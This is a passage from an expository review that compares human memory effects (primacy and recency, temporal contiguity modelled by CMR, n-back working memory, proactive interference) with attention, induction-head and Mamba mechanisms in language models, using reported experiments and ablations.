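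However, this U disappears in a deep network. The last token keeps 0.625 of its share in each layer, so after ten layers it has 0.009 and the first token has 0.87. Real models have dozens of layers and still respond strongly to recent tokens. Herasimchyk and colleagues therefore measured $\lambda$ in each layer by comparing the size of what attention adds with the size of what passes through. They also included a third influence, positional encoding, which represents the order of the tokens. Many positional encodings make attention weaker at greater distances, which favours recent tokens again.

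With these additions, the theory can make quantitative predictions about trained models. Herasimchyk and colleagues predicted how influence is distributed over the positions of a text for ten models, with 3 to 176 billion parameters, on three collections of text. They compared these predictions with how much a small change at each position affects the probability of the predicted token. On a scale where 0 means identical distributions and 1 means that all the influence is at opposite ends of the text, the average error was 0.09. It was 0.62 without residual connections and 0.60 with $\lambda$ fixed at one half.

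The measured values of $\lambda$ come from trained models, so a good fit doesn't show that architecture alone produces the U. But Herasimchyk and colleagues also made new predictions about the effect of making every attention layer's output 20% stronger or weaker, before testing the change in six models. They predicted that stronger attention would shift influence towards the beginning of the text, and weaker attention towards the end. Influence shifted in the predicted direction in all 24 comparisons, although four of the shifts were too small to distinguish from zero. Most shifts were smaller than predicted, probably because later layers respond to the altered input in ways the theory leaves out.

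### Influence and retrieval

Chowdhury tested whether the U exists before training. A network with random weights has learned no associations between queries and keys, so each position averages over all earlier positions almost equally, as in the example with four tokens. For a long text and $H$ layers without residual connections, the influence of a token at relative position $x$, where 0 is the beginning and 1 the end, is

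$$\rho(x)=\frac{1}{(H-1)!}\left(\ln\frac1x\right)^{H-1}$$

If each token attends equally to itself and every earlier token, one layer gives all positions the same influence on the last token's output. With two layers, a position's influence relative to the average is about 2.3 a tenth of the way through the text, 0.69 in the middle and 0.11 nine tenths of the way through. Residual connections then sharply increase the influence of the last token.

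Chowdhury built a 24-layer Qwen2 network with random weights, gave it 2,048 tokens and measured how much a small change at each position would alter the final vector. Plotted by position, this influence formed a lopsided U, and its ranking of positions correlated at 0.99 with the theory's. Removing the positional encoding made almost no difference, so the common view that positional encoding causes the U can't be right for untrained networks. The U remained in the trained version of the same network, where the ratio of highest to lowest influence was about 1,000, up from about 100 before training.

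This influence is a gradient, and Chowdhury doesn't claim that it measures retrieval accuracy. An untrained network can't answer questions, so its accuracy can't be lower for the middle of a text. Herasimchyk and colleagues also leave the link to retrieval for future work.

There is good reason to doubt that average influence and retrieval errors are closely linked. Herasimchyk and colleagues found a U-shaped influence profile in the base version of Qwen3-8B, but in Li and colleagues' retrieval test, Qwen3-8B's accuracy in English differed by only 3.5 points between the best and worst positions. The two studies used texts of different lengths, and probably different versions of the model, but a strong bias in average influence evidently doesn't have to cause large errors. Influence averaged over many texts mostly reflects tokens that don't matter much. When one passage contains the answer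 to a question, attention heads can give it a large weight wherever it is.

The spike at the last token also can't explain why models do well when the answer is in the last document. In these tests, the question comes after the documents, so the last token belongs to the question. The advantage has to extend back over many tokens to help the last document. In Chowdhury's trained network, it covered roughly the last 10 to 15% of the text, which the simple theory doesn't predict. Positional encoding or training could produce that spread.

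### Where the explanations disagree

Salvatore and colleagues use both retrieval demands and architecture in their explanation, and the structural theorists accept that training matters. Asking what each factor would predict on its own is still useful.

| Test | If only retrieval demands mattered | If only structure mattered |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | No preference for any position | A U before any training |
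| Model that reads in both directions | The same curve as other models with the same training | No built-in primacy |
| Altered training data | A curve that follows the data | Much the same curve |

The results for untrained networks support the structural explanation, but only for how much influence each position in the text has, not for accuracy. Someone who thinks retrieval demands determine accuracy can still accept the U-shaped curve in untrained Qwen2 as a starting point that training may strengthen or overcome.

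T5, which reads in both directions, also supports the structural explanation, because its curve was flat even though it had the same free recall task as the models that developed primacy. But *Information Representation Fairness in Long-Document Embeddings* (2026) cites a study of encoders, which also read in both directions and turn a text into a single vector. Changes at the beginning of a text affected that vector more than the same changes in the middle or at the end. A causal mask can't be the reason, because these encoders don't have one. They may have learned this bias from their training texts, many of which probably state their main point early.

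Wu and colleagues ran the most direct test of altered training data. They trained small attention networks on sequences of eight items, each followed by a label, and then asked for the label of one item. When the item was equally likely to come from any position, the networks favoured the beginning, with no U-shaped pattern, and the bias was stronger in deeper networks. When the item always came from the first or last position during training, networks with a positional encoding performed best at both ends and worst in the middle, with or without a causal mask. Networks with a mask but no positional encoding learned to favour only the beginning.

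So in these networks, the architecture contributed a bias towards the beginning, and the U-shaped curve required suitable training data. The networks were far simpler than a language model, and Salvatore and colleagues' GPT-2 models developed a U-shaped curve from data that favoured only the end. But in both studies, the same architecture produced different curves after different training, which a purely structural explanation can't account for.

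Evidence from a full-sized model supports the same conclusion. In *Revealing the Learning Dynamics of Long-Context Continual Pre-training* (2026), researchers continued training the Hunyuan-A13B base model on long texts. At first, the model gave the correct answer an especially low probability when a text had 16,000 to 64,000 tokens and the relevant sentence was 30 to 80% of the way through it. Further training greatly reduced this effect, even though the mask and the residual connections stayed in place. The new data's retrieval demands may not have caused this, because the model also got better at handling long texts in general. Researchers could test this by training two copies of the model on equally long texts, where only one copy's texts often require information from the middle.

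### A model without attention

Mamba is a language model that uses no self-attention, so it provides a check on explanations that depend on it. As it reads, it maintains a memory of fixed size and updates it with every token. In simplified form, each channel of this memory follows the rule

$$h_t=A_t h_{t-1}+B_t x_t$$

where $x_t$ is the new input, $B_t$ determines how strongly it is stored, and $A_t$, a number between 0 and 1, determines how much of the old content survives.

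In *Emergence of Primacy and Recency Effect in Mamba*, Airlangga, AlQuabeh and colleagues (2025) gave two such models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, lists of facts like "Mike likes Sara. Olivier likes Alice." and then a prompt such as "Mike likes". On lists of 8 to 128 facts, the models were more accurate for facts near the start and end than for those in the middle. Self-attention and attention sinks are therefore not necessary for primacy and recency. The finding agrees with Salvatore and colleagues' view that the effects depend on reading in one direction. But these models had already been trained on ordinary text, so the pattern could also have come from that text. Training Mamba on the free recall and running span tasks would help to separate these two explanations.

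Models may recall recent facts better because those facts have had less time to decay. Airlangga and colleagues tested this explanation by inserting random tokens between the list and the question, much as Glanzer and Cunitz had people count before recalling a list. Accuracy fell most for recent facts, as the two-store theory of memory predicts. However, it also fell at every other position, whereas in people the distraction leaves primacy intact.

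To explain primacy, Airlangga and colleagues looked for channels that retain early information until the end of the text, those where the product of all $A_t$ values stays high. Many of these channels were in a few layers. When the researchers erased the content of these channels at the first fact, the larger model's recall of that fact dropped sharply. Erasing the same number of random channels had little effect.

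The ablation shows that the model uses these channels to remember the first fact, but not why it remembers that fact better than one in the middle. Every $A_t$ is at most 1, so a channel that preserves the first fact over the whole text must preserve any later fact at least as well. Slow decay alone would make recall improve towards the end of the text. The advantage of the first fact must come from how the model stores it or from weaker interference by other facts.

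A further experiment suggests a reason. Mamba normally starts with an empty memory, so nothing already stored interferes with the first fact. When Airlangga and colleagues filled one layer's memory with random values before the text began, accuracy in the middle of the list improved and the U became flatter.

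## Recall in order: a model of human episodic memory and the induction head

In free recall, people may say the words of a list in any order, but after one word they tend to say another from a nearby position, more often a later one than an earlier one. Psychologists call this temporal contiguity and explain it with a mathematical model of episodic memory, which is memory for particular events and when they happened. When a word from a list is repeated, language models also tend to continue the list from there, and researchers have identified attention heads that are largely responsible. This raises the question of whether the psychological model adds anything to the explanation based on attention heads.

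### Contiguity in people

Kahana (1996), in *Associative retrieval processes in free recall*, introduced the usual way to measure the effect. If someone recalls the fifth word on a list and then the sixth, the transition has a lag of +1. Going from the fifth word to the third is a lag of −2. For each lag $l$, one calculates

$$\text{CRP}(l)=\frac{\text{number of transitions with lag } l}{\text{number of times such a transition was possible}}$$

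In people, the conditional response probability (CRP) is highest at a lag of +1, followed by −1, +2 and −2, and keeps falling as the distance grows.

People recall neighbouring words together even when 16 seconds of distraction separate each word from the next, according to *Internally generated time in the rodent hippocampus is logarithmically compressed*. Something must therefore connect the words for longer than they stay in short-term memory.

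### The context maintenance and retrieval model

In the context maintenance and retrieval (CMR) model, which Polyn, Norman and Kahana published in 2009, the connection is a slowly changing mental context. Lohnas (2024), in *A Retrieved Context Model of Serial Recall and Free Recall*, sets out its equations. Each word $i$ has a vector $f_i$, and the context is another vector, $c_i$, which changes with every word:

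$$c_i=\rho\,c_{i-1}+\beta\,c_i^{\text{in}}$$

While a person studies a list of new words, the input $c_i^{\text{in}}$ is the word's vector. The number $\beta$, between 0 and 1, sets how much each word changes the context, and $\rho$ keeps the context vector at length 1. The context is therefore a record of recent words in which older ones gradually fade.

The model also stores two sets of associations. One leads from each word to the context that preceded it, and the other leads from that context back to the word. When a person recalls word $j$, the word brings back a mixture of itself and its old context:

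$$c^{\text{in}}=(1-\gamma)\,f_j+\gamma\,c_{j-1}$$

This input updates the current context, which then serves as the cue for the next word. The more a word's stored context overlaps with the cue, the more likely the person is to recall that word.

An example with invented values shows why this produces contiguity. Suppose someone has just recalled the third of five words, with $\beta=0.6$, $\rho=0.8$ and $\gamma=0.8$. If we ignore the context left over from earlier recalls, the overlaps are:

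| Candidate | Lag | Overlap with the third word | Overlap with its old context | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First word | −2 | 0 | 0.64 | 0.51 |
| Second word | −1 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Fourth word | +1 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| Fifth word | +2 | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.61 |

The old context is equally similar to the contexts before and after it, so it favours neighbours in both directions. The third word joined the context only after the person studied it, so it favours only later words. Together, these two effects produce the human ranking of +1, −1, +2 and −2.

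If instead $\beta=1$ and $\gamma=0$, the context contains only the latest word, so the fourth word gets a total of 1 and the others get 0. The model then recalls the list in strict order.

### How an induction head works

An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and attends to the token that followed it. Suppose a model reads "light cat table water light cat". At the second "cat", an induction head attends to "table" and raises the probability that "table" comes next.

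The head depends on an earlier layer, because the vector for "table" doesn't initially encode that "cat" came before it. Researchers have found two ways small transformers can solve this problem.

- In K-composition, an earlier head adds information about the preceding token to every position. The position of "table" then carries the information "preceded by cat". The induction head compares the current token, "cat", with this information and finds a match.
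- In Q-composition, an earlier head finds the first "cat" and brings its position, 2, to the current token. The induction head then looks for position 3.

The letters K and Q stand for the key and the query.

To find induction heads in a trained model, researchers give it a list of $N$ random tokens twice in a row and calculate

$$I=\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{i=N+1}^{2N-1}\alpha_{i,\,i-N+1}$$

where $\alpha_{i,j}$ is the attention weight from position $i$ to position $j$. In a repeated four-word list, the second "cat" is at position 6, and the formula picks out its weight on position 3, "table". A head that always puts all its weight on the right token scores 1. This score measures only where a head looks. A full induction head must also make the token it finds more probable.

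### Where the two accounts correspond

Ji-An, Benna and colleagues (2024) noticed in *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* that CMR goes through nearly the same steps as a Q-composition head.

| Step | Induction head (Q-composition) | CMR |
|---|---|---|
| Find the earlier occurrence | An earlier head matches the current token with previous tokens | The word activates its stored association |
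| Bring something back | The token's old position | The word's old context |
| Move on to the next item | The induction head's weights turn position $j$ into $j+1$ | Adding the word itself turns $c_{j-1}$ into something close to $c_j$ |
| Retrieve that item | Attend to that position and copy the token | Follow the association from context to word |

The resemblance is partly mathematical. What word $k$ brings back from the list through its stored associations is

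$$\sum_{i<k}(f_i\cdot f_k)\,c_{i-1}$$

This is self-attention without the softmax, where the current word is the query, earlier words are the keys and their contexts are the values.

Unlike a transformer, which can process the positions of a prompt in parallel, CMR builds up its context word by word. K-composition, which never retrieves an old position, also has no such counterpart in CMR. Ji-An and colleagues warn that it is unclear whether CMR can serve as a mechanistic model of larger transformers.

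Ji-An and colleagues did not test this, but one could do so by ablating the earlier heads that each route depends on. If a large model works like CMR, it should lose its ability to continue a list when the heads that find duplicate tokens are ablated, but not when those that pass on the preceding token are.

The researchers measured how well CMR describes the heads' attention. They gave twelve models a shuffled list of 100 common tokens twice and averaged each head's raw attention scores, before the softmax, at lags from −5 to +5. Then they searched for the CMR parameters that best reproduced each head's curve. A head's "CMR distance" is the mean squared error of this best fit, scaled by the variance of the scores.

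For the 20 heads with the highest induction scores, the average distance from the CMR fit was 0.11, compared with 1.0 for bell curves with the same number of parameters. The difference is less impressive than it looks. If the variance is calculated across lags, a flat line through the average also has a distance of exactly 1. A narrow bell curve centred on +1 should do much better than that for a head that peaks there, so the bell curves used may not have been the best-fitting ones. CMR also has four adjustable parameters and was fitted to only eleven points per head, so a good fit isn't very surprising.

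CMR also fitted some heads that aren't induction heads, including one that attends to the earlier copy of the current token, so a good fit doesn't show that a head continues lists.

To test whether the CMR-like heads matter, Ji-An and colleagues ablated the 10% of heads with the smallest distances and measured how much better each model predicted the 500th token of ordinary text than the 50th. In most models, ablating these heads reduced this improvement more than ablating random heads did. They point out that some other property of these heads could be responsible. Many of them are also induction heads, so the mechanistic account predicts the same result.

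### Removing the heads

Mistry, Bajaj and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Episodic Memory in Transformers*, tested the models' output directly. They trained small GPT-2 models, gave them 500 common tokens in random order, and then repeated the one from the middle. After about 1,000 training steps, the probability of the token at lag +1 had increased roughly tenfold.

They then ablated every head with an induction score above 0.01, about 5% of the total, and the contiguity effect disappeared. Ablating the same number of other heads from the same layers had a much smaller effect. Matching the layers matters because removing heads from some layers may do more general damage than removing them from others.

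Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, ran a similar experiment on base and instruct models of 7 to 9 billion parameters from four families. Each prompt contained 500 common English words in random order, followed by a repeat of the word from the middle of the list. Some words, such as "blue" and "sky", go together regardless of their position, so the researchers averaged the results over 5,000 random orders.

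Five of the eight models had a clear peak at lag +1 and almost no increase at −1, +2 or other nearby lags. Base Mistral peaked at lag 0, which means it tended to repeat the same word. Both Llama models had nearly flat curves with a slight rise at +1. Some models also slightly favoured words near the end of the list, a recency effect.

The table shows the probability of the word at lag +1. For the instruct models, the column for intact models shows results with one random head ablated, which is the closest condition to intact in the published tables.

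| Model | Intact | 100 induction heads ablated | 100 random heads ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 0.10% | 0.09% | 0.93% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruct | 0.07% | 0.06% | 0.17% |
| Mistral 7B, base | 0.06% | 0.01% | 0.09% |
| Mistral 7B, instruct | 4.37% | 1.42% | 6.87% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, base | 0.17% | 0.03% | 0.27% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, instruct | 0.54% | 0.02% | 0.59% |
| Gemma 2 9B, base | 7.13% | 0.21% | 0.48% |
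| Gemma 2 9B, instruct | 0.50% | 0.16% | 1.44% |

Ablating induction heads lowered the probability in every model, though only slightly in Llama, where it was already low. Ablating random heads raised it in all but one model. Bajaj and colleagues suggest that some heads normally counteract the induction heads, so removing them strengthens the tendency to continue the list. The heads that suppress copied words, discussed under repetition priming, are obvious candidates, but this experiment didn't identify the heads involved.

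Base Gemma is the exception. It had the strongest tendency to continue the list, but lost most of it whether the researchers removed 100 induction heads or 100 random ones. When they removed fewer heads, removing induction heads mostly had the larger effect. The probability of continuing the list was 5.9% after removing ten induction heads and 9.6% after removing ten random ones. With 50 heads removed, it was 0.3% and 3.7%. With 20, however, removing induction heads had a slightly smaller effect than removing random ones (5.3% and 4.8%).

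All these probabilities are small. Guessing evenly among the 500 words would give each one 0.2%, and several of the intact models assign less than that. One repeated word is weak evidence that a whole list is about to repeat, so a good predictor of text might reasonably give the next word a low probability. If so, repeating two or three words in a row should raise that probability sharply.

The Llama models can recall in order when the prompt makes the task clear. Bajaj and colleagues also used prompts with a series of 14-letter lists, each followed by an exact repetition, and had the models reproduce the last list. The instruct version of Llama followed a letter with the correct next one 98% of the time. This fell to 28% with 50 induction heads ablated, but only to 90% with 50 random heads ablated. The instruct version of Qwen scored 0% with 50 induction heads ablated and 100% with 50 random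 heads ablated. Larger ablations are less informative, because this Qwen model also failed completely with 100 random heads ablated. Mistral and Gemma did not learn the task reliably.

### What the human theory got right and wrong

In people, contiguity is graded and extends in both directions. If the models had a similar memory, the words at −1 and +2 should also have become more probable, but they did not. Mistry and colleagues found that attention scores in their GPT-2 models declined gradually, but only at positive lags, and the effect usually faded within two to four tokens. In people, contiguity can extend over hundreds of seconds.

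The softmax might explain how graded attention can produce such a sharp peak in the output. If a head's raw score is 6 at lag +1 and 3 at lag +2, the softmax gives the nearer token about 20 times as much weight. The raw scores that Ji-An and colleagues fitted may therefore resemble human recall more closely than the resulting behaviour does.

A defender of CMR could reply that the comparison used the wrong human task. In serial recall tests, people repeat a list in its original order. Lohnas adapts CMR to these tests by weakening backward associations and associations between words with related meanings, and by making recall usually start with the first word. But if CMR can produce both graded recall and strict order, the shape of the lag curve can't be strong evidence for or against it unless researchers fix the parameters in advance.

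CMR has more success with the claim that recall depends on what came before the current word. In *Beyond Semantics*, Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2025) tested this with five short "episodes" separated by 200 random tokens. Each episode had its own first token, then a token that all five shared, then its own final token. For example, if the shared token were A, two of the episodes might be B-A-H and X-A-M. If the prompt then ended with "X A", the correct continuation would be M.

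An induction head that matched only the current token would find A five times and could not distinguish M from the other four final tokens. CMR ranks M higher because its context still contains a trace of X. With $\beta=0.6$, $\rho=0.8$ and $\gamma=0$, and ignoring older words, the overlap is 0.59 for M and 0.36 for each of the other four. Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Gemma gave the correct token the highest probability in most positions. When the researchers ablated induction heads, the probabilities often spread across the final tokens of several episodes.

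This result also limits how CMR can explain the sharp peak at +1. The simplest setting that produces strict order, $\beta=1$ and $\gamma=0$, erases the trace of X, so all five final tokens would be equally likely. A slightly smaller $\beta$ and a strong preference for the best match could produce both results, but that would mean choosing the parameters to fit the data.

The mechanistic account can also explain the result if real induction heads match more than one token. Earlier layers may have added information about X to the vector for A before the induction heads operate. CMR's success here therefore supports the general idea of context, but doesn't show that the models update context the way CMR does.

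### Does CMR add anything to the mechanism?

CMR adds little to the explanation of the peak at +1, because the definition of an induction head already implies that the next token should become more probable and that ablating such heads should reduce this effect.

CMR could be more useful where the simple definition of an induction head is incomplete. An ideal induction head attends only to the next token, but many real ones also give fairly high scores to the tokens around it. Ji-An and colleagues suggest that these nearby tokens let the model continue even when it has encoded the next token poorly. One could test this by restricting each head's attention to the next token (lag +1). If they are right, the model should get worse at continuing lists with missing or garbled words, but not at continuing intact ones.

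A psychological description can also apply to systems that have no attention heads. In the 2025 study, Bajaj and colleagues found the +1 peak in Mamba and the related Falcon-Mamba. Ablating the 5 to 10% of channels that contributed most to the effect reduced it more than ablating random channels. Induction heads can't cause the peak in these models, but "retrieval of the next item" describes what both they and transformers do.

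The same generality makes a correspondence with CMR weaker evidence about any one mechanism. In *Sequence-to-sequence models with attention mechanistically map to the architecture of human memory*, Salvatore and Zhang (2025) map CMR onto recurrent translation networks with attention, which have different parts from a transformer. They argue that engineers seeking good performance and psychologists seeking a good fit to human data arrived at similar designs because retrieving old contexts is useful. This is a computational account of why such a design might appear, but it doesn't show which network implements CMR.

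The most productive idea from the human theory may be context reinstatement, in which remembering an event also brings back when it happened. Pink, Vo and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Context Reinstatement Drives Episodic-Like Order Memory in Long-Context Language Models*, tested it against the rival idea that people and models work out the order of events from the plot. They gave two Llama 3.1 models all of Agatha Christie's *The Murder of Roger Ackroyd*, followed by two 50-word passages, and asked which came first in the book. They also tested 97 people who had recently read it. Both people and models were more accurate when the passages were further apart.

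Shuffling the novel in blocks of four sentences made no significant difference to the models' accuracy, which suggests that they did not rely on the plot. In each model, Pink and colleagues then found one attention head that retrieved information about how far into the text a passage had occurred. This information lay along a single direction in the head's output. Removing that direction while the model read the two test passages reduced accuracy by 10 to 15%, to near chance. In the smaller model, strengthening it by a factor of 1.75 raised accuracy by up to 9%. They repeated the removal for every head in the smaller model and found no other that was necessary for high accuracy.

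So the psychological theory led to a discriminating prediction and helped researchers find a mechanism that the standard account of induction heads doesn't include. But the head retrieves something simpler than the context in CMR. It indicates roughly where in the book a passage occurred, whereas a context in CMR also contains a fading record of the preceding words.

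## Working memory: is a model that fails a memory test short of memory?

Working memory is the limited store in which people hold and update information while they use it. Most people can repeat about seven digits in order, and a common estimate of the limit is four chunks, each of which can be a complex idea. Some researchers who gave language models working memory tests concluded that the models have a similar limit.

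A shortage of memory would be a strange explanation for a transformer failing a memory test, because a transformer, unlike a person, can still attend to everything in its input. The model may instead have failed to find the right item, to use it, or to interpret the test correctly.

Psychologists also disagree about what limits people's working memory. One theory is that the limit is attention rather than storage, and that people need attention to keep hold of relevant information when other information interferes.

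### The n-back task

In an n-back task, people see letters one at a time and say whether each one matches the letter $n$ places earlier. In this 2-back example, the only match is the third letter:

| Letter | k | t | k | r | r | s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two places earlier | none | none | k | t | k | r |
| Match? | no | no | yes | no | no | no |

The second "r" is a lure, because it repeats a letter from the wrong distance. People make most of their false alarms on lures.

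Gong, Wan and Wang (2023), in *Working Memory Capacity of ChatGPT*, gave GPT-3.5 fifty sequences of 24 letters for each $n$ from 1 to 3. They scored it with a measure from signal detection theory:

$$d'=z(\text{hit rate})-z(\text{false alarm rate})$$

where $z$ converts a proportion into standard deviations of a normal distribution. Guessing gives 0, while 84% hits with 16% false alarms gives about 2. Gong and colleagues defined a model's capacity as the $n$ at which $d'$ falls to about 1. For GPT-3.5 this was 3, and people's performance also drops markedly at 3-back. They suggested that the low-level mechanisms might be similar too.

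Gong and colleagues chose the threshold of 1, and a different one would have given a different capacity. GPT-4 did far better, but they didn't test it beyond 3-back. In a version where the model tracked an X moving around a grid, capacity was higher on larger grids. There would be no reason to expect this if working memory were a store with a fixed number of places. Gong and colleagues suggest that successive positions might interfere less on a larger grid.

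### Is attention spread too thin?

Gong and Zhang (2024), in *Self-Attention Limits Working Memory Capacity of Transformer-Based Models*, looked for the cause in self-attention. They trained tiny transformers, with one layer and one attention head, on n-back sequences. During training, the attention weights gradually concentrated on the letter $n$ places back. Gong and Zhang measured how spread out the weights remained by their entropy:

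$$H=-\sum_{i=1}^{24}\sum_{j\le i}\alpha_{ij}\log\alpha_{ij}$$

The entropy of the attention weights is zero if every position puts all its weight on one letter. As $n$ increased, entropy rose and accuracy fell, which led to the proposal that spreading attention causes the capacity limit. But most of the networks with more layers or heads were over 95% accurate at every $n$ tested, which already made the explanation doubtful for large models.

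Gong (2026) later revised this account in *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory*. A single attention layer outputs a weighted average of letters, and an average with fixed weights can't show whether two letters are equal. Suppose "k" counts as 1, "t" counts as 0, and the network gives half its weight to each of the two letters it has to compare. The matching pairs kk and tt produce 1 and 0, and the non-matching pairs kt and tk both produce 0.5, so matching and non-matching pairs have the same average, 0.5. The network can detect a match only if its attention changes when the letters match. Attending to exactly the right positions doesn't help by itself, and sharpening the trained networks' attention made them worse at 1-back to 5-back.

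A second layer can compare the two letters directly. Two-layer networks with learned position codes had a $d'$ above 6 at every $n$ from 1 to 6. Xiong, Ji-An and colleagues (2026) also trained a two-layer transformer to solve working memory tasks perfectly (*Human-like Working Memory Interference in Large Language Models*). Transformers can therefore do n-back easily if trained on it, so we need another explanation for why much larger language models do it badly.

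### Forgetting the letter or doing another task

Hu and Lewis (2024), in *Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?*, proposed that weaker models misunderstand the task or drift away from it. They used Gong and colleagues' sequences but made each model name the earlier letter it was comparing. The table shows how often each model named the right letter.

| Model | 1-back | 2-back | 3-back |
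|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 14B | 100% | 9% | 8% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 100% | 57% | 36% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 100% | 51% | 43% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 100% | 99% | 93% |

In the 2-back task, Qwen almost always named the letter one place back, as if it were doing the 1-back task. If a person did this, an experimenter would explain the instructions again. Hu and Lewis tried this with Qwen, using short examples and immediate corrections, but in ten attempts it never got two in a row right. Gemma began with the right rule and switched to 1-back about halfway through the sequence.

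Hu and Lewis tested whether Gemma falls back on the most recent letter because it has too little memory. They filled in the first part of its record of earlier answers with ones that followed the 1-back rule, and the longer that part was, the more often Gemma continued with 1-back. The number of letters it had to keep track of stayed the same, so limited storage doesn't explain this result. A model that copies the pattern of its earlier answers, however, should behave this way.

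In another version, the models recited the last $n$ letters before answering. Even the weakest models improved greatly, so the letters were available to them. Hu and Lewis treat this version only as a comparison, because it lets the model rehearse, which people have no time to do.

However, misunderstanding the task doesn't explain all the errors. Llama 3.1 70B named the right letter 75% of the time at 8-back and 57% at 10-back. Worked examples of all the easier versions raised these figures to 80% and 72%, but accuracy was still lower at 10-back. For every $n$ up to 9, the model also gave the correct rule's answers a higher probability than those of any other rule from 1-back to 10-back, so it seems to have identified the correct rule.

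### Finding the letter and misreading it

Gong tested how well 15 models, with 70 million to 14 billion parameters, perform once drift is under control. Each prompt included three solved sequences and the correct answers to all earlier letters, so the models could not build on their own mistakes. Even so, the median $d'$ fell from 2.57 at 1-back to 0.91 at 4-back. The rule that best fitted a model's answers differed from the instructed one in only 14 of 90 cases. At 2-back, the models wrongly answered "match" to 79% of lures from neighbouring distances, but to only 4% of other non-matches.

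Two explanations predict these lure errors. Attention may spread from the right letter to its neighbours, or it may select the right letter while the content of other letters corrupts the comparison.

The clearest evidence comes from matches that the models missed. The attention heads most important for the task attended to something other than the matching letter on only 7 to 16% of these trials, depending on $n$. The rate was similar, 9 to 12%, when the models correctly reported a match, so failing to find the letter can't be the main reason for the misses.

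On lures, the same heads usually did attend to the wrong letter. Gong's explanation is that they attend to any earlier copy of the current letter, and a later step has to check how far back it was. A simple classifier trained on the models' internal vectors could tell 2-back matches from lures almost perfectly, including on most trials where the model itself mistook a lure for a match. So the models had computed the distance, but it had little effect on their answers.

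Gong then intervened on the models. The figures are median changes in $d'$ at 2-back to 4-back.

| Intervention | Change in $d'$ |
|---|---|
| Ablate the ten most important heads | −0.93 |
| Ablate ten random heads in the same layers | 0.00 |
| Sharpen the top three heads' attention | +0.05 |
| Half erase the identity of every earlier letter except the right one | +0.60 |
| Erase a random part of the vectors of the same size | −0.03 |

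Erasing the other letters helped in 42 of 43 comparisons. In the largest model, it raised $d'$ at 3-back from 1.60 to 3.38, which is higher than the same model's normal score at 2-back.

This last intervention is less specific evidence for interference than it seems, because it would also help a model whose attention strayed to a neighbouring letter, by leaving less there to misread. The small effect of sharpening and the results for missed matches better distinguish interference from misdirected attention. But sharpening can't correct a head that already prefers the lure, so the case against misdirected attention is stronger for misses than for false alarms.

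Xiong and colleagues also found that suppressing the content of the letters improves performance. Psychologists contributed a lot here, since both the lures and the idea of interference come from research on people. But these results support a theory in which the items are available and compete when they are needed, rather than one in which the store is too small.

*A Language Model with Limited Memory Capacity Captures Interference* (2023) compares attention in a transformer to human memory retrieval. Queries are like the cues people use to search memory, and keys are like the features of remembered items. In both cases, similar items can compete. But GPT-2 Small has 144 attention heads, and if each one retrieves something, the model performs 144 retrievals at every word. In theories of human memory, even one retrieval takes effort and is imperfect.

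### Old values that block new ones

Proactive interference occurs when something learned earlier makes it harder to recall something newer. Wang and Sun (2025) tested for it in *Unable to Forget* by giving a model a stream of updates such as "fruit: apple; tool: saw; fruit: pear; tool: hammer; fruit: plum", then asking for the latest value in each category, here "plum" and "hammer". The full test had 46 categories and up to several hundred updates to each.

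Accuracy fell towards zero roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of updates, so each doubling lowered accuracy by about the same number of percentage points. Most errors were earlier values of the right category, but at high interference the models increasingly gave values that had never appeared. The latest values come just before the question, so neglect of the middle of a long text can't explain these failures. People's accuracy on the task, by contrast, levels off as updates accumulate.

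Among 30 open models, the number of parameters predicted a model's resistance to interference, but the maximum text length it accepts did not, even though longer streams are also longer texts. Parameter count and maximum text length together accounted for 26% of the variation in resistance.

In another test, Wang and Sun kept the text the same length and changed only how many categories the model had to track and report. Llama 4 Maverick's accuracy was almost perfect with two categories and below 5% with 46. Accuracy also fell when the values were longer, just as people recall longer words less well. Wang and Sun conclude that all these demands draw on one limited resource, like human working memory.

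Interference between similar items is enough to explain the effect of more updates. It doesn't obviously explain the effect of longer values, but that effect doesn't require a shared resource either. The longer values were strings of joined words, such as "AppleOrangeBanana". If a model independently gets each word right 90% of the time and the whole string must be correct, it will succeed with ten words only about 35% of the time ($0.9^{10}$).

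The number of tracked categories is better evidence for a shared limit, because each category has the same number of old values however many the model has to report. But reporting 46 values also requires a much longer answer, in which earlier values may interfere with later ones. One could separate these two explanations by telling the model to track all 46 categories and then asking about only one. Accuracy should stay low if tracking uses up a limited store, but recover if the difficulty comes from reporting many values.

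Wang and Sun also tried to get the models to forget. Instructions to disregard earlier values barely helped, and errors then clustered around the place where the instruction appeared. It worked much better to insert a fake exchange in which the assistant had already answered the question and the user began a new list. With it, Gemini 2.0 Flash was as accurate after 150 updates as it normally was after 30 to 45. Announcing a new session did little. A limit on working memory doesn't predict which of these prompts will work. The models may have learned from conversations that an answered question is finished, but that is also an explanation after the fact.

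### One capacity or several?

If a single capacity explains these results, models that do well on one memory test should do well on others. Chattaraj and Raj (2026), in *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, gave 39 models similar streams of updates and asked for either the first or the latest value in each category. The two scores correlated at only 0.21. OpenAI's o1 scored 186 out of 188 for first values and 22 for latest ones, while Claude Opus 4.5 scored 178 and 170. Larger models were better at recalling first values but not reliably better at recalling the latest ones, which conflicts with Wang and Sun's result for model size.

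With 39 models, the true correlation could be as high as 0.49. Most models were also nearly perfect on first values up to 50 updates, which leaves less variation to correlate. But all 39 did better on first values than on latest ones. In comparable experiments on people, new information usually disrupts old information more than the reverse, so a prediction based on the human pattern would have had the direction wrong.

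de Langis, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Memory, Weak Control*, gave six open models several standard tests. In operation span, one has to remember numbers while checking sums.

| Test | Six models | People (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| 3-back | 67–85% | 75% |
| Operation span | 92–99% | 53% |
| Repeating 50 digits | 99–100% | 0% |
| Repeating 15 digits backwards | 0–83% | 0% |

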